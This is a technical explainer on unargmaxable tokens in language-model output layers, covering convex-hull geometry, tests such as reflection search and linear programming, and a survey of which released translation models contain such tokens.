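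However, the regions of hidden states for some combinations become extremely small. The five failures on BioASQ do not contradict the theorem, because the software could not detect regions smaller than its numerical tolerance. Of the 9,995 combinations that passed, only 8,174 had a region large enough to contain a ball of radius 1 when hidden-state entries were limited to between −10,000 and 10,000. The ordinary layer of the same d had only 880 possible combinations, but 879 of them had a region that large.

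Grivas and colleagues trace the small regions to the determinants of the square blocks formed by taking as many rows of the fixed Fourier matrix as it has columns. The guarantee requires all these determinants to be nonzero and have the same sign, but their squares sum to 1. With thousands of labels, there are so many blocks that most determinants must be tiny. Because all the rows have the same length, a tiny determinant means that some rows are nearly combinations of others, which shrinks the regions between them. The trainable columns give the regions more room, and they preserve the guarantee because the network can always set the corresponding hidden-state entries to zero.

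A language model would face a similar tradeoff. Suppose GPT-2 small used all of its 768 dimensions for a cyclic polytope, with evenly spaced angles and vectors scaled to length 1. Any 384 tokens could then take the top places in any order. But a hidden state pointing along a token's vector would need a length of about 2,000 to give that token a probability of one half. With random vectors, the length would be 11, but these rankings would not be guaranteed.

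## Methods for testing whether a token can come first

For any token in a released model, a short piece of evidence can show whether the token is argmaxable. That evidence is hard to find among hundreds of thousands of vectors in thousands of dimensions.

### Evidence that anyone can check

Token t is argmaxable if it scores strictly highest at some hidden state h. To check a given h, we run the output layer on it once and compare the scores. In a layer without bias terms, t is not argmaxable if its output vector w_t is a convex combination of the other output vectors w_i. To check a given set of weights α_i, we confirm that they are at least zero, sum to one and satisfy Σ α_i w_i = w_t. If the layer has bias terms, the weights must also satisfy Σ α_i b_i ≥ b_t.

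Computer scientists call such evidence a certificate, because it lets us confirm an answer without trusting the program that produced it. Every token has exactly one of the two certificates, and both are short. A hidden state is d numbers, and by Carathéodory's theorem we can rewrite any convex combination of points in d dimensions using at most d + 1 of them. For gpt-oss-20b, d is 2,880, so at most 2,881 of the 201,088 tokens need positive weights.

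Guessing, sampling and reflecting can prove that a token is argmaxable by finding a hidden state for which it comes first, but they can't prove that it isn't. A linear programme or a shortest-distance calculation can prove either.

### Why not compute the whole hull?

Quickhull, a popular algorithm for convex hulls, would also determine whether each token can come first, for all tokens at once. It lists the hull's facets, the flat pieces that make up its surface, but their number can grow exponentially with the dimension. For example, in d dimensions, the 2d points that lie one unit from the origin along each axis, in both directions, form a shape with 2^d facets. This shape is a square with 4 sides in two dimensions and an octahedron with 8 faces in three. In the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small, it has about 10^231 facets, though it is formed by only 1,536 points.

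Demeter and colleagues found Quickhull intractably slow above ten dimensions. It also lists every facet of the hull, which is far more than we need. All 1,536 points in the example are corners, and we can prove this with 1,536 hidden states, one for each point.

Quickhull is still useful for checking other methods in low dimensions. *Unargmaxable* (andreasgrv, 2022), the code that Grivas and colleagues released with their paper, includes a script that generates random output vectors and compares its results with Quickhull's when d is below ten.

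### Guessing a hidden state

The guess that needs the least computation is h = w_t. Token t then scores |w_t|², and it comes first if every other token's dot product with w_t is smaller. Multiplying the unembedding matrix by its transpose tests the whole vocabulary at once.

If the guess fails, we learn nothing about whether t is argmaxable. Suppose the toy vocabulary gains a token F at (1, 0.75), slightly outside the edge between A and B. At h = (1, 0.75), F scores 1.56 but A scores 2, so the guess fails. But F is a corner of the hull, and it comes first at h = (2, 3), where it scores 4.25 and A and B each score 4.

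The result of guessing h = w_t depends on where the origin is, although whether the token can come first does not. For example, if there are no biases, a token whose output vector is zero ties with all the others at this h, even if its vector is a corner of the convex hull. Subtracting the average output vector from every row first is a precaution that takes little computation.

Another option is to draw hidden states in random directions and record which token wins each time. Every win proves that the token can come first. If a token doesn't win in N draws, this only limits the share of directions in which it can win. For a token with share p, the chance of missing it every time is (1 − p)^N, which is below 5% once p exceeds about 3/N. A million draws without a win therefore suggest a share below 3 in a million. With 201,088 tokens and no biases, the average share is only 5 in a million,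 so this is weak evidence that anything is wrong with the token.

Sampling works much less well for tokens with short vectors. Suppose all the output vectors in a matrix the size of gpt-oss-20b's point in random directions and have length 1, except for one token's vector, which has length 0.5. By a rough calculation, this token comes first in only about one random draw in 10^17. But it also comes first at h = w_t, where it scores 0.25 and the next-highest token scores about 0.04.

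We can also use hidden states recorded while the model processes real text. If a token ranks first for one of them, this is stronger evidence, because it shows that the network actually produces a hidden state that puts the token first, not only that such a state is mathematically possible. If the token never ranks first, that still doesn't show that it is interior.

### The reflection search

Grivas and colleagues devised a search that starts from h = w_t and uses each failure to improve the guess. At each step, it finds the token i that currently scores highest. If that is t, the search ends. Otherwise, it reflects h across the hyperplane where t and i tie, as if in a mirror:

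h ← h + 2s·(w_t − w_i)/|w_t − w_i|²

Here s is i's score minus t's score. After the reflection, t's score is higher than i's by s, though another token may now score higher than both. The search stops if it has not succeeded after 2,500 steps.

For F, the search starts at h = (1, 0.75), where A leads F by 0.4375. The difference F − A is (−1, 0.75), and its squared length is 1.5625. The step is therefore 2 × 0.4375/1.5625 = 0.56 times this difference, which moves h to (0.44, 1.17). F is now 0.4375 ahead of A, but B has overtaken both. Three more reflections put F first:

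| Reflections | h | A | B | F | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0.75) | 2.000 | 0.500 | 1.563 | A |
| 1 | (0.440, 1.170) | 0.880 | 1.900 | 1.318 | B |
| 2 | (0.859, 0.908) | 1.718 | 0.958 | 1.540 | A |
| 3 | (0.631, 1.079) | 1.263 | 1.526 | 1.441 | B |
| 4 | (0.693, 1.040) | 1.386 | 1.388 | 1.473 | F |

C and D score lower than F throughout. The same search for D keeps moving around the plane until it reaches the step limit.

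The search makes progress whenever there is something to find. Suppose t comes first at some hidden state h*. Then h* is on t's side of the mirror and h is on the other side, so each reflection brings h closer to h*. If the winning region contains a ball of radius r around h*, the steps can have a total length of at most

|h₀ − h*|²/(2r)

where h₀ is the starting point. In exact arithmetic, it follows that the search for an argmaxable token either succeeds after finitely many steps or gets stuck exactly on a tie. But the number of steps can be very large when r is small, so giving up after 2,500 doesn't prove that the token is unargmaxable.

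The search is usually quick. In the language models that Grivas and colleagues tested, it took fewer than 1.2 steps per token on average. In some translation models, it took thousands of steps for certain tokens, and the arrangement of the vectors seemed to matter more than their number. The search left 8, 3 and 366 tokens undecided in three Chinese-to-English models that differed only in their random starting weights, and all of these tokens turned out to be argmaxable.

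The published algorithm stops as soon as the argmax function returns t, so it could pass one of two tokens that always tie because their output vectors are identical. Requiring t to score strictly higher than every other token avoids this error.

### Eliminating directions

Demeter and colleagues instead tried to rule out every possible hidden state. Token i scores at least as high as token t for any hidden state within 90 degrees of the direction from w_t to w_i, so none of those hidden states can put t first. Each competitor therefore rules out half of all directions, and t is unargmaxable if no directions remain.

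In two dimensions, we can mark the excluded directions on a circle. Seen from D, the vectors of A, B and C lie at angles of 0, 127 and 233 degrees. Each vector excludes the half-circle centred on its angle, and together the three half-circles cover the whole circle, so D is inside the convex hull. Seen from A, the half-circles of the other vectors leave a gap of 113 degrees, which is A's winning region.

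In higher dimensions, there are too many directions to mark individually. For d = 50, a full grid with a resolution of about 1.4 degrees would have more than 10^100 cells. Demeter and colleagues instead divided each "ordinal plane" of the space into 256 arcs, each about 1.4 degrees wide, and eliminated the arcs within an angle ω of each difference vector, with ω between 70 and 83 degrees depending on the model. Their paper doesn't explain how the algorithm combines the results from different planes.

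A test that treats the planes separately can label tokens incorrectly. Consider the 12 points in three dimensions that have one coordinate equal to zero and the other two equal to 1 or −1, and add a token at (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). Projected onto any of the three coordinate planes, the 12 points have a square with corners at (±1, ±1) as their convex hull, and the token is strictly inside it at (0.9, 0.9). The test would therefore label the token as unable to come first. But the token does come first at h = (1, 1, 1), which lies in none of the three planes, because it scores 2.7 there and none of the 12 points scores more than 2.

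The validation doesn't show whether this happened. Demeter and colleagues compared the algorithm with an exact hull for the first 10 dimensions of their 100-dimensional mixture model. Nearly all the words it labelled interior were interior, and it found 68% of the interior words. But dropping the other 90 coordinates makes the problem much easier, because every interior word stays interior (the same weights still reproduce its vector) and many corners become interior too. If most words are interior in 10 dimensions, even a poor test will rarely be wrong when it labels a word interior. In 100 or 200 dimensions, interior words may be rare, and the same test could be wrong most of the time.

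In high dimensions, the labels therefore do not prove that a word can never come first. Running a search such as the reflection method on the labelled words would have tested this directly, since a single hidden state that makes a word the top prediction shows that its label is wrong.

### The largest ball in the winning region

The V − 1 inequalities that define t's winning region are linear in h, so a linear programme can determine whether any h satisfies them all. Grivas and colleagues chose a version that also finds the largest ball in the winning region. Its centre is known as the Chebyshev centre. The programme is:

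maximise r, subject to

(w_i − w_t)·h + (b_i − b_t) + r·|w_i − w_t| ≤ 0 for every other token i,

−100 ≤ h_j ≤ 100 for every entry of h, and r > 0

The distance from h to the hyperplane where t and i tie is t's lead over i, divided by |w_i − w_t|. Each inequality therefore requires h to be on t's side of one of these hyperplanes and at least r away from it.

For example, if D has a bias of 1 and the other tokens in the original toy vocabulary have none, D comes first inside a triangle with corners (2/3, 1), (2/3, −1) and (−2/3, 0). The largest ball is the triangle's inscribed circle, with centre (1/6, 0) and radius ½. At the centre, D leads A by 0.75 and B and C by 1.25 each. Dividing each lead by the distance between D's output vector and the other token's (1.5 for A, 2.5 for B and C) gives the radius, ½.

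The radius r measures how precise the hidden state has to be, since t comes first for any hidden state within r of the centre. But without biases, r is proportional to the size of the box, so it means little by itself.

If no h satisfies the inequalities, the token is unargmaxable within the box. Linear programming theory then guarantees convex weights for which

100·‖w_t − Σ α_i w_i‖₁ + b_t − Σ α_i b_i ≤ 0

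where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. These weights are a certificate for the boxed problem. They reproduce w_t exactly if there are no biases, but with biases they may only come close, and then a larger hidden state might still put t first.

This seems to have happened in the translation models. In one Arabic-to-English model, the reflection search failed on 40 tokens, but Grivas and colleagues counted 184 as unargmaxable. They used the linear programme both when the search failed and when it found a winning hidden state outside the box. At least 144 of the 184 tokens can therefore probably come first, but only at hidden states outside the box. Calling these tokens unargmaxable is reasonable only if the model's real hidden states stay inside the box.

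Grivas and colleagues found the linear programme slow for vocabularies of more than 1,000 tokens, so they used it only on tokens that the reflection search hadn't settled. They checked all 150 of their models this way in three days on a 12-core desktop processor, testing ten tokens in parallel. They used Gurobi, a commercial solver, for the linear programmes.

### The shortest distance to the hull

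For a layer without biases, the nearest-point construction from the proof also works as a test. If the distance from w_t to the hull of the other output vectors is positive, the construction gives a hidden state for which token t scores higher than every other token. If the distance is zero, the weights that produce the nearest point prove that no such hidden state exists.

苏 proposed this test in April 2022 as an alternative to the linear programme, and suggested solving it with the Frank–Wolfe method. 苏剑林 (2022), in *Multitask Learning Chat (Part 2)*, had described the steps two months earlier for a different problem, finding a change to a model that improves its performance on several tasks at once. Applied to tokens, the method keeps a point q in the hull, along with the weights that produce it, and repeats three steps:

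1. Set h = w_t − q and find the highest-scoring token i other than t.
2. Move q along the line towards w_i, to the point on the segment nearest to w_t.
3. Update the weights. If q moved a fraction γ of the way, multiply all of them by 1 − γ and add γ to the weight of token i.

We first run the output layer on a hidden state h to score every token. If token t scores higher than every other token, we have shown that t can come first and can stop.

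For the same token F, if q starts at A, then h = (−1, 0.75) and B scores highest. The point nearest to F on the segment from A to B is about (0.96, 0.69), so the next hidden state points in the direction (2, 3), where F comes first. This method needs one move, compared with four for the reflection search.

To test D, we can start q at A. B and C then tie for the highest score. If we move towards B and then C, q ends up 0.035 from D, with weights of 0.491, 0.260 and 0.250 on A, B and C. The exact weights are ½, ¼ and ¼. Further steps bring q closer, but the method may never reach w_t exactly. To get a certificate, we can take the tokens with positive weights and solve the linear equations for the exact weights. If these are all at least zero, the token is unargmaxable.

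How quickly q approaches an interior token depends on how deep the token lies. If the hull has diameter at most L and contains a ball of radius ρ around w_t, each step reduces the squared distance from q to w_t by at least a fraction ρ²/L². For a token just below the surface, ρ is small, so the method can take a very long time.

苏剑林 also gives a simpler version that moves q a preset fraction, 1/(k + 1), of the way toward the chosen vector at step k, so that q is the average of the vectors chosen so far. Another suggestion is to calculate all the dot products between the vectors once and store them. This makes sense for a handful of tasks, but for 201,088 tokens the table would have 40 billion entries.

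The test ignores bias terms, so a distance of zero proves a token unargmaxable only in a layer without biases, or with equal ones.

### Numerical tolerance

Linear programming software works with rounded numbers and treats an inequality as satisfied if the violation is small enough. Gurobi's default tolerance is 10⁻⁶, so if it reports a hidden state at which t leads by 10⁻⁷, t may actually trail by several times that amount. A lead that small doesn't show whether t can come first.

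The strict condition r > 0 causes a similar problem, because the software can't distinguish a very small positive number from zero. In the later thesis, Grivas replaced it with r > 10⁻⁸, since the smallest tolerance that Gurobi allows is 10⁻⁹. If the programme finds no solution, this shows only that no ball with a radius above 10⁻⁸ fits in the winning region with its centre in the box. Grivas noticed extremely small regions for combinations of labels, but not for single tokens. V tokens have at most V winning regions, while the number of label combinations grows exponentially with the number of labels.

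Small margins occur in released models, for example in the cluster of nearly identical output vectors in Qwen2.5-0.5B. If the model has no biases, lengthening h increases the lead, but it also increases the rounding errors in the logits.

To confirm that a token t is argmaxable, we recompute all V logits in 64-bit arithmetic from the model's stored weights and the hidden state that the software returns. For d = 4,096 and vectors whose lengths multiply to about 100, rounding changes the difference between two logits by less than 10⁻¹⁰. If t still leads by 10⁻⁷, rounding can't explain the lead, so t is argmaxable.

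However, a lead this small may disappear when the model runs. Between 16 and 32, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are about 0.000002 apart, and numbers in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, are 0.125 apart. Rounding the logits to either format can therefore erase a lead of 10⁻⁷.

Confirming that a token is unargmaxable takes more care, because the computed average Σ α_i w_i usually differs from w_t by a tiny amount, and a token could be outside the hull by just that amount. If w_t is well inside the hull, we can solve for the weights on d + 1 suitable tokens in higher precision. When the smallest weight is clearly larger than its possible error, the true weights are all positive, which proves that the token is unargmaxable. For D, the smallest weight is ¼, which is much larger than the possible error.

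A token on the surface of the hull has no safety margin, because an arbitrarily small change can move it outside. Identical rows are the easiest case, since a program can compare the stored numbers directly. Other cases may require exact arithmetic with fractions. This is possible because every stored weight is a binary fraction, but it is slow in thousands of dimensions.

### Checking a current vocabulary

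Qwen3.5-9B has 248,320 output vectors with 4,096 entries each, so one run of its output layer takes about a billion multiplications. Trying h = w_t for every token takes about 2.5 × 10^14 multiplications. A processor that performs 10^12 multiplications per second would need about four minutes, and a graphics processor a hundred times faster would need a few seconds. Working in blocks and keeping only the highest scores avoids storing all 62 billion scores, which would take about 250 gigabytes.

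If this leaves 1% of the tokens undecided and each takes all 2,500 steps of the reflection search, the search adds about 6 × 10^15 multiplications, or a little under two hours on the slower processor. If the search is as easy as in the language models that Grivas and colleagues tested, far fewer tokens will need it.

The linear programme is the bottleneck. For one token, it has 248,319 inequalities in 4,097 unknowns, and its table of coefficients takes about 8 gigabytes in 64-bit numbers. A standard way to shrink it is to start with only a few thousand competing tokens. If t can't come first against them, it can't come first against the whole vocabulary. If it can, we run the output layer at the hidden state we found, add the other tokens that score at least as high as t to the competitors, and solve again. We stop when we find either a hidden state at which t beats every other token or a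 set of competitors that t can't beat all at once.

Anyone running the check must first decide whether to count unused padding rows. If these rows are identical, they are all unargmaxable simply because their scores always tie.

According to *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024), outputs collected through an API can be enough to identify unargmaxable tokens, without access to the model's files. These outputs reveal the space of logits the model can produce, which lets us reconstruct the output vectors up to an invertible linear transformation. The transformation can change the hull's shape, but any token vector inside the hull stays inside.

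The costs below are for one token in Qwen3.5-9B, with one "run" meaning a billion multiplications.

| Method | What it can prove | Possible error | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quickhull | Either answer, without biases | Rounding near the surface | Impractical above about 10 dimensions |
| h = w_t | Argmaxable | Misses argmaxable tokens | 1 run |
| Random directions | Argmaxable | Misses tokens with small regions | 1 run per draw, shared by all tokens |
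| Reflection search | Argmaxable | Gives up on some argmaxable tokens | 1 to 2,500 runs |
| Angle elimination | Neither, in high dimensions | Can mislabel tokens either way | Angles to 248,319 other vectors |
| Linear programme | Either answer, within the box | Misses regions below the tolerance | 248,319 inequalities in 4,097 unknowns |
| Frank–Wolfe | Either answer, without biases | Can stop undecided near the surface | 1 run per step, plus solving for exact weights |

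## How many such tokens real models have

In 2022, Grivas and colleagues ran the largest search for unargmaxable tokens, covering 150 released models. They found such tokens in 13 translation models and in none of the seven language models they tested. Comparing these results with how many such tokens would arise by chance in an untrained output layer helps show whether that is many or few.

### What chance predicts

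Suppose there are no bias terms and every entry of every output vector is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The vectors then form a round cloud centred on the origin.

A token at the exact centre of this cloud is almost certainly interior. The centre lies outside the hull only if some hidden state gives every other token a positive score. A theorem James Wendel published in 1962 gives the probability of this for V random vectors in d dimensions. It equals the chance of getting fewer than d heads in V − 1 tosses of a fair coin. For four vectors in the plane, that is the chance of at most one head in three tosses, which is one half. The probability is one half whenever V = 2d, and it falls quickly as V grows beyond that. With GPT-2 small's 50,257 tokens and 768 dimensions, it is about 1 in 10^13,400. The theorem holds for any continuous distribution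 that is symmetric about the centre, not only the normal distribution.

Random vectors are rarely near the centre. The squared length of each vector is a sum of 768 squares that average 1, so a typical length is √768, or 27.7. Even the shortest of the 50,257 vectors is nearly 25 long.

A vector this long almost certainly gives its own token the top score when h = w_t. The other tokens' scores, divided by the length of w_t, are then standard normal draws. The highest of 50,256 such draws is typically about 4.2 and rarely above √(2 ln V), which is about 4.7. Token t's own score, divided in the same way, is the length of w_t, 27.7. Adding up the chances of failure over all pairs of tokens shows that the probability of any token failing this test is below V²/2^(d/2 + 1), which is less than 1 in 10^106.

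If the hull contains a ball of radius ρ around the centre, any vector shorter than ρ lies inside the hull. The hull contains this ball exactly when, in every direction, some output vector reaches at least as far as ρ. In a direction chosen without looking at the vectors, the farthest one reaches about 4.2. Choosing the direction to suit the vectors can make this maximum smaller. Adjusting the direction's d coordinates can reduce how far roughly the d farthest vectors reach, and the next-farthest then reaches about √(2 ln(V/d)).

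*On the optimal objective value of random linear programs* (Bakhshi, Ostrowski and Tikhomirov, 2024) proves that this estimate is correct to leading order when d and V/d are both large. The hull contains a ball of about this radius and extends hardly any farther in any direction fixed in advance. For GPT-2 small's dimensions, the formula gives a radius of 2.9.

The formula overestimates the distance to the hull's surface at moderate sizes. Bakhshi and colleagues ran simulations in 50 dimensions and measured the inverse of this distance. Converted to distances, their averages are about 1.98 for 1,000 vectors, where the formula gives 2.45, and about 3.08 for 20,000 vectors, where it gives 3.46. A similar correction for GPT-2 small would reduce the distance from 2.9 to about 2.5.

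If we add one more token to this random vocabulary, its fate therefore depends on its length:

| Length of the added vector | Result |
|---|---|
| Below about 2.5 | Interior |
| Between about 2.5 and 4.7 | Can come first, but the guess h = w_t may miss it |
| Above about 4.7 | Comes first at h = w_t |

The hull is shaped rather like a sea urchin, with a small core and 50,257 long spines. It would become round only with vastly more points. *Estimating the probability that a given vector is in the convex hull* (2021) notes that the hull of n normally distributed points is approximately a ball, with a radius of order √(ln n), once n is large enough. For that ball to contain a vector of typical length, V must be around e^(d/2), which is about 10^167 tokens in 768 dimensions.

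In few dimensions, however, nearly all points lie inside the hull. Of 10,000 normally distributed points in a plane, only about 15 are corners of the hull. *Absorption probabilities for Gaussian polytopes, and regular spherical simplices* (Kabluchko and Zaporozhets, 2017) gives exact formulas for the probability that the hull contains a point at a given distance from the origin, or another random point. For GPT-2's sizes, the rough estimate is enough because the gap between 2.5 and 27.7 is so wide.

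Grivas and colleagues looked for the crossover by simulation. They drew the output vectors and biases of 10,000 tokens uniformly between −1 and 1 and increased d step by step. Beyond d = 30, they no longer expected any unargmaxable tokens. The estimates for normal vectors give about the same crossover. In 30 dimensions, the shortest of 10,000 such vectors has a length of about 3, and the hull's corrected radius is also about 3. The agreement is partly luck, since uniform entries produce fewer very short vectors and the simulation included biases. The reflection search also became easier as d grew further, until most tokens needed at most one step.

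### The survey of 150 models

The seven language models were two versions each of BERT, RoBERTa and XLM-RoBERTa, plus GPT-2. All but GPT-2 fill in gaps in a text instead of continuing it. Grivas and colleagues included these gap-filling models because people were using them to answer questions by filling a slot in a template with the top-scoring word. A model used this way could never give an unargmaxable word as its answer. In all seven models, the reflection search found, for every token, a hidden state that makes that token the top prediction, so the slower linear programme was not needed.

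The 143 translation models came from four sources:

| Source | Models | Network type | d | Output bias | Models with unargmaxable tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helsinki (OPUS) | 32 | Transformer | 512 | yes | 13 |
| FAIR | 4 | Transformer | 1,024 | no | 0 |
| Edinburgh | 82 | LSTM (recurrent) | 500 or 512 | yes | 0 |
| Bergamot | 25 | Transformer | 256, 512 or 1,024 | yes | 0 |

All the positive results therefore came from one family of models, which researchers in Helsinki trained on OPUS, a large collection of translated texts. A width of 512 can't be the whole explanation, since the Edinburgh models were no wider and the smallest Bergamot models were half as wide. Output biases can't be the whole explanation either, since the Edinburgh and Bergamot models also had them.

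Within the Helsinki family, the numbers ranged from 1 to 184:

| Translation model | Undecided after the reflection search | Counted as unargmaxable |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic to English | 40 | 184 |
| Russian to English | 90 | 159 |
| Bulgarian to English | 93 | 53 |
| French to Russian | 34 | 43 |
| English to Greek | 75 | 42 |
| English to Russian | 98 | 34 |
| Spanish to Greek | 67 | 32 |
| Spanish to Russian | 42 | 18 |
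| Finnish to Greek | 57 | 8 |
| German to Greek | 115 | 6 |
| Japanese to English | 109 | 2 |
| English to Arabic | 21 | 2 |
| Spanish to Arabic | 17 | 1 |

None of the six models that translate into Hebrew had any. Nor did a second Japanese-to-English model.

These counts leave out part of each vocabulary. The Helsinki models use one vocabulary for both languages, but a model that translates from Russian into English doesn't have to produce Russian tokens. Grivas and colleagues therefore checked only tokens in the target language, and chose language pairs with different scripts so that they could recognise those tokens by their letters. They also skipped tokens containing digits or punctuation, although translations need punctuation. A complete count could be higher.

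### Which tokens they were

Most of the tokens (307) were single characters. Only two were recognisable word stems: "erecti" in the Bulgarian-to-English model and "Предварительны", the beginning of a Russian word for "preliminary", in the English-to-Russian one. The rest included the marker for unknown text and short strings of unusual Unicode characters, such as odd combinations of accented Greek letters.

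Grivas and colleagues traced both stems to quirks of the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. It normally splits words containing these stems differently. It produced "erecti" only for misspellings and rare forms, many from clinical texts, such as "erecti0n" with a zero. The Russian stem occurred twice, once with a capital letter and once because of an unusual character encoding.

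They concluded that the effect on translation should be small, because the tokens were rare and the models could write the same text with other tokens. A model that cannot produce a token from a misspelling might even spell the word correctly instead. They based this conclusion on inspecting the tokens, not on measuring translation quality.

The argument works well for the two stems and for the unknown-text marker, which no reader wants in a translation. It is weaker for single characters, which can't be built from smaller pieces of text. If the model can't choose the token for a character, it can write that character only as part of a longer token, which would matter if people need the character, for example in a name. Grivas and colleagues warned that unargmaxable outputs could leave some groups unrepresented, though they reported no such case.

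Translation systems also usually use beam search instead of greedy decoding. Beam search keeps several partial translations at each step and compares their total probabilities. An unargmaxable token can therefore end up in the final translation, for example when it ranks second at its step. The survey left open how much such tokens matter under beam search.

### More tokens than the search had flagged

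In three rows of the table, the last number is larger than the one before it. As explained for the Arabic-to-English model, this is probably because the last column also includes tokens for which the reflection search succeeded only at a hidden state outside the box.

The excess is 144 tokens for Arabic to English, 69 for Russian to English and 9 for French to Russian. At least 222 of the 584 tokens in the last column can therefore come first, but apparently only outside the box. That leaves at most 362 that no hidden state of any size can put first. The true number could be much lower, because a failed search doesn't prove that a token can never come first, and the other ten models may also have tokens that come first only outside the box.

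Whether the 222 tokens matter in practice depends on how large the hidden states of those three models become. Grivas and colleagues recorded hidden states only for two other models, so they did not check this for the three models where the box made the most visible difference.

This also limits what we can learn about the convex hull from the survey. A token whose output vector is outside the hull of the others is the top prediction at some sufficiently long hidden state, so the 362 or fewer tokens that are never the top prediction must be interior. The other 222 may or may not be interior, and an interior token with a high enough bias would not be counted. Grivas and colleagues didn't report how many of the vectors were interior, so the finding that 13 models have unargmaxable tokens doesn't mean that 13 models have tokens inside the hull.

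### Two totals for the same tokens

The survey also gives inconsistent totals for the different tokens it found. One sentence gives the number of unique unargmaxable tokens as 427, then says that 307 out of 476 are single characters. Grivas repeated both totals in the thesis two years later.

We can't tell from the counts for individual models whether 427 or 476 is the correct total. The counts add up to 584, but that sum includes a token twice if it is unargmaxable in two models. If models with the same target language shared as many of these tokens as possible, there would be only 271 different ones. Both totals lie between these limits, and one of them may be left over from an earlier count. Single characters are the majority in either case, making up 72% of the tokens if the total is 427 and 64% if it is 476.

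### Why width is not the whole story

For random vectors, only the numbers of tokens and dimensions matter, and a wider layer is always easier to check. The trained models didn't follow this pattern.

The clearest example is the Bergamot collection, which contains large "teacher" models and smaller "student" models trained on the teachers' translations. The teachers have 1,024 dimensions and the students 256 or 512. With random output vectors, the students would be harder to check, but they were easier. The reflection search settled every token in every student model, nearly always in fewer than 10 steps. It needed far more steps for the teachers and left five tokens undecided in four models that translate to or from Estonian. The linear programme then showed that all five could be the top prediction.

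The output vectors of the four models from FAIR, Facebook's research laboratory, differ even more from random vectors. The models have 1,024 dimensions and no output biases, so if their vectors were random, every token would be expected to win at h = w_t. But the search failed to find a winning h for 5, 64, 173 and 184 tokens in the four models. All of these tokens proved to be argmaxable, so none of the tokens tested lies inside the hull, but these can win only in regions that were hard to find with the search.

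The number of undecided tokens also depends on the starting weights. It ranged from 3 to 366 in the Chinese-to-English models, and from 2 to 8 in four Turkish-to-English models that differed only in their random seed. The count from one trained model is therefore a poor guide to the count its developers would get if they trained it again, even with the same data and design.

Beyond the link with rare tokens, Grivas and colleagues didn't identify a cause, because the models differed in too many ways at once. The training text may play a part, judging by the student models, which were trained on machine translations instead of the original data used to train their teachers.

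### A second check, in a model with a memory

*Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* tested for interior tokens for a different reason, as part of a study of a language model with a memory attached. The memory stores a hidden state and the token that came next for each of nearly 150 million positions in the training text, a collection of Wikipedia articles called WikiText-103. To make a prediction, the model looks up the 1,024 stored states closest to the current one and blends their next tokens into its own probabilities.

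Stolen probability was a possible explanation for the benefit of this lookup because the memory compares hidden states by distance, so a stored state is always the best match for itself, wherever it lies. The lookup could therefore make a word the top prediction even if the word's vector lay inside the hull in an ordinary output layer.

The memory couldn't do so every time, because it contributed 27% of the final probability in the best blend. Even if all 1,024 neighbours gave the same word, that word would come first only if the ordinary model's top prediction was less than 37 percentage points ahead of it.

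There were no tokens to bring back. The model had about 33,000 tokens and output vectors with 1,024 entries, and none of the vectors was inside the hull of the others. The same was true of the model in which Khandelwal and colleagues first demonstrated the method, which had a vocabulary of about 260,000 words. But a hull test on the whole matrix doesn't fully describe which words that older model can rank first, because it used adaptive softmax, which scores rare words in two stages, first a group and then a word within the group.

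### Models from 2024 to 2026

Few published checks cover newer models. Pappalardo's hull test included Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5, both from 2024. But there seems to be no published survey as large as the 2022 one for recent open-weight models, and no token-by-token results for models such as gpt-oss-20b, Phi-4-mini or Qwen3.5-9B.

The closest recent work, by Meyer and colleagues, limits how many different sequences a transformer can produce, rather than counting tokens that can never be the top prediction. If the transformer's hidden states have d entries between −r and r, and it can't distinguish values less than ε apart, a prompt of m tokens can lead to at most (1 + 2r/ε)^(dm) different outputs. This rules out most long sequences, but it can't show that any single token is unreachable. With d = 768, a one-token prompt and precision so low that 2r/ε = 1, the limit would still be 2^768, or about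 10^231, far more than the number of tokens in any vocabulary.

For now, we have to rely on a geometric estimate. The next table shows the estimate for random vectors applied to several output layers. The last column shows how short a vector would have to be, compared with a typical one, to fall inside the hull.

| Output layer | V | d | Typical length | Hull radius (leading order) | Radius as share of length |
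|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWD-LSTM, smallest | 33,278 | 50 | 7.1 | 3.6 | 51% |
| AWD-LSTM, largest | 33,278 | 200 | 14.1 | 3.2 | 23% |
| GPT-2 small | 50,257 | 768 | 27.7 | 2.9 | 10% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 201,088 | 2,880 | 53.7 | 2.9 | 5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 248,320 | 4,096 | 64.0 | 2.9 | 4% |
| Kimi K3 | 163,840 | 7,168 | 84.7 | 2.5 | 3% |

Larger vocabularies hardly affect the radius, because it depends on the logarithm of V/d, while the typical length grows with √d. According to *Frame Representation Hypothesis* (2024), language models usually have between 50,000 and 300,000 tokens and between 1,024 and 16,384 dimensions. Even with 300,000 tokens in 1,024 dimensions, the least favourable combination in these ranges, the radius is only about 11% of the typical length.

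If the output vectors were random, no row of the table would have any interior tokens, including the first. In 50 dimensions, even the shortest of 33,278 random vectors has a length of about 4.4. If the thousands of words labelled interior in 2020 really were interior, training must have moved them there.

Trained vectors spread further in some directions than in others. Meyer and colleagues cite earlier findings that the vectors inside transformers vary mostly along a small number of directions. Stretching a set of vectors doesn't change which tokens are interior, because stretching is an invertible linear transformation. An interior token has to be unusually close to the average in every direction at once, relative to how widely the other tokens are spread in that direction.

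Some evidence suggests that such tokens are uncommon. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* found that the Pythia models' output vectors have roughly normally distributed lengths, and suggested that output vectors generally lie near the surface of a sphere. If they were all distinct and exactly on a sphere, every token could be the top prediction. In thousands of dimensions, modest differences in length would rule out few tokens unless the vectors were also arranged unusually.

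The Helsinki results are also a poor guide to current models because current models have no output biases. With RMSNorm before the output layer and no biases, the box can't exclude a token, and only the hull can. The surveyed models closest to this design are GPT-2 and the four from FAIR, which also lack output biases, and none of their tested tokens was unargmaxable.

Almost all ordinary tokens in a current model, and quite possibly all of them, should therefore be argmaxable. The most likely exceptions are tokens whose output vectors training has hardly changed, such as padding tokens and tokens that never occur in the training text. Many developers use weight decay, which shrinks a model's parameters slightly at every training step. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay setting of 0.1, 100,000 steps would shrink a vector that nothing else moves to about 5% of its starting length,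 which is close to the threshold for gpt-oss-20b in the table. Whether such a vector ends up inside the hull depends on whether the other vectors surround the origin and whether other updates push it away.

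## Glitch tokens: impossible to produce, or only very hard?

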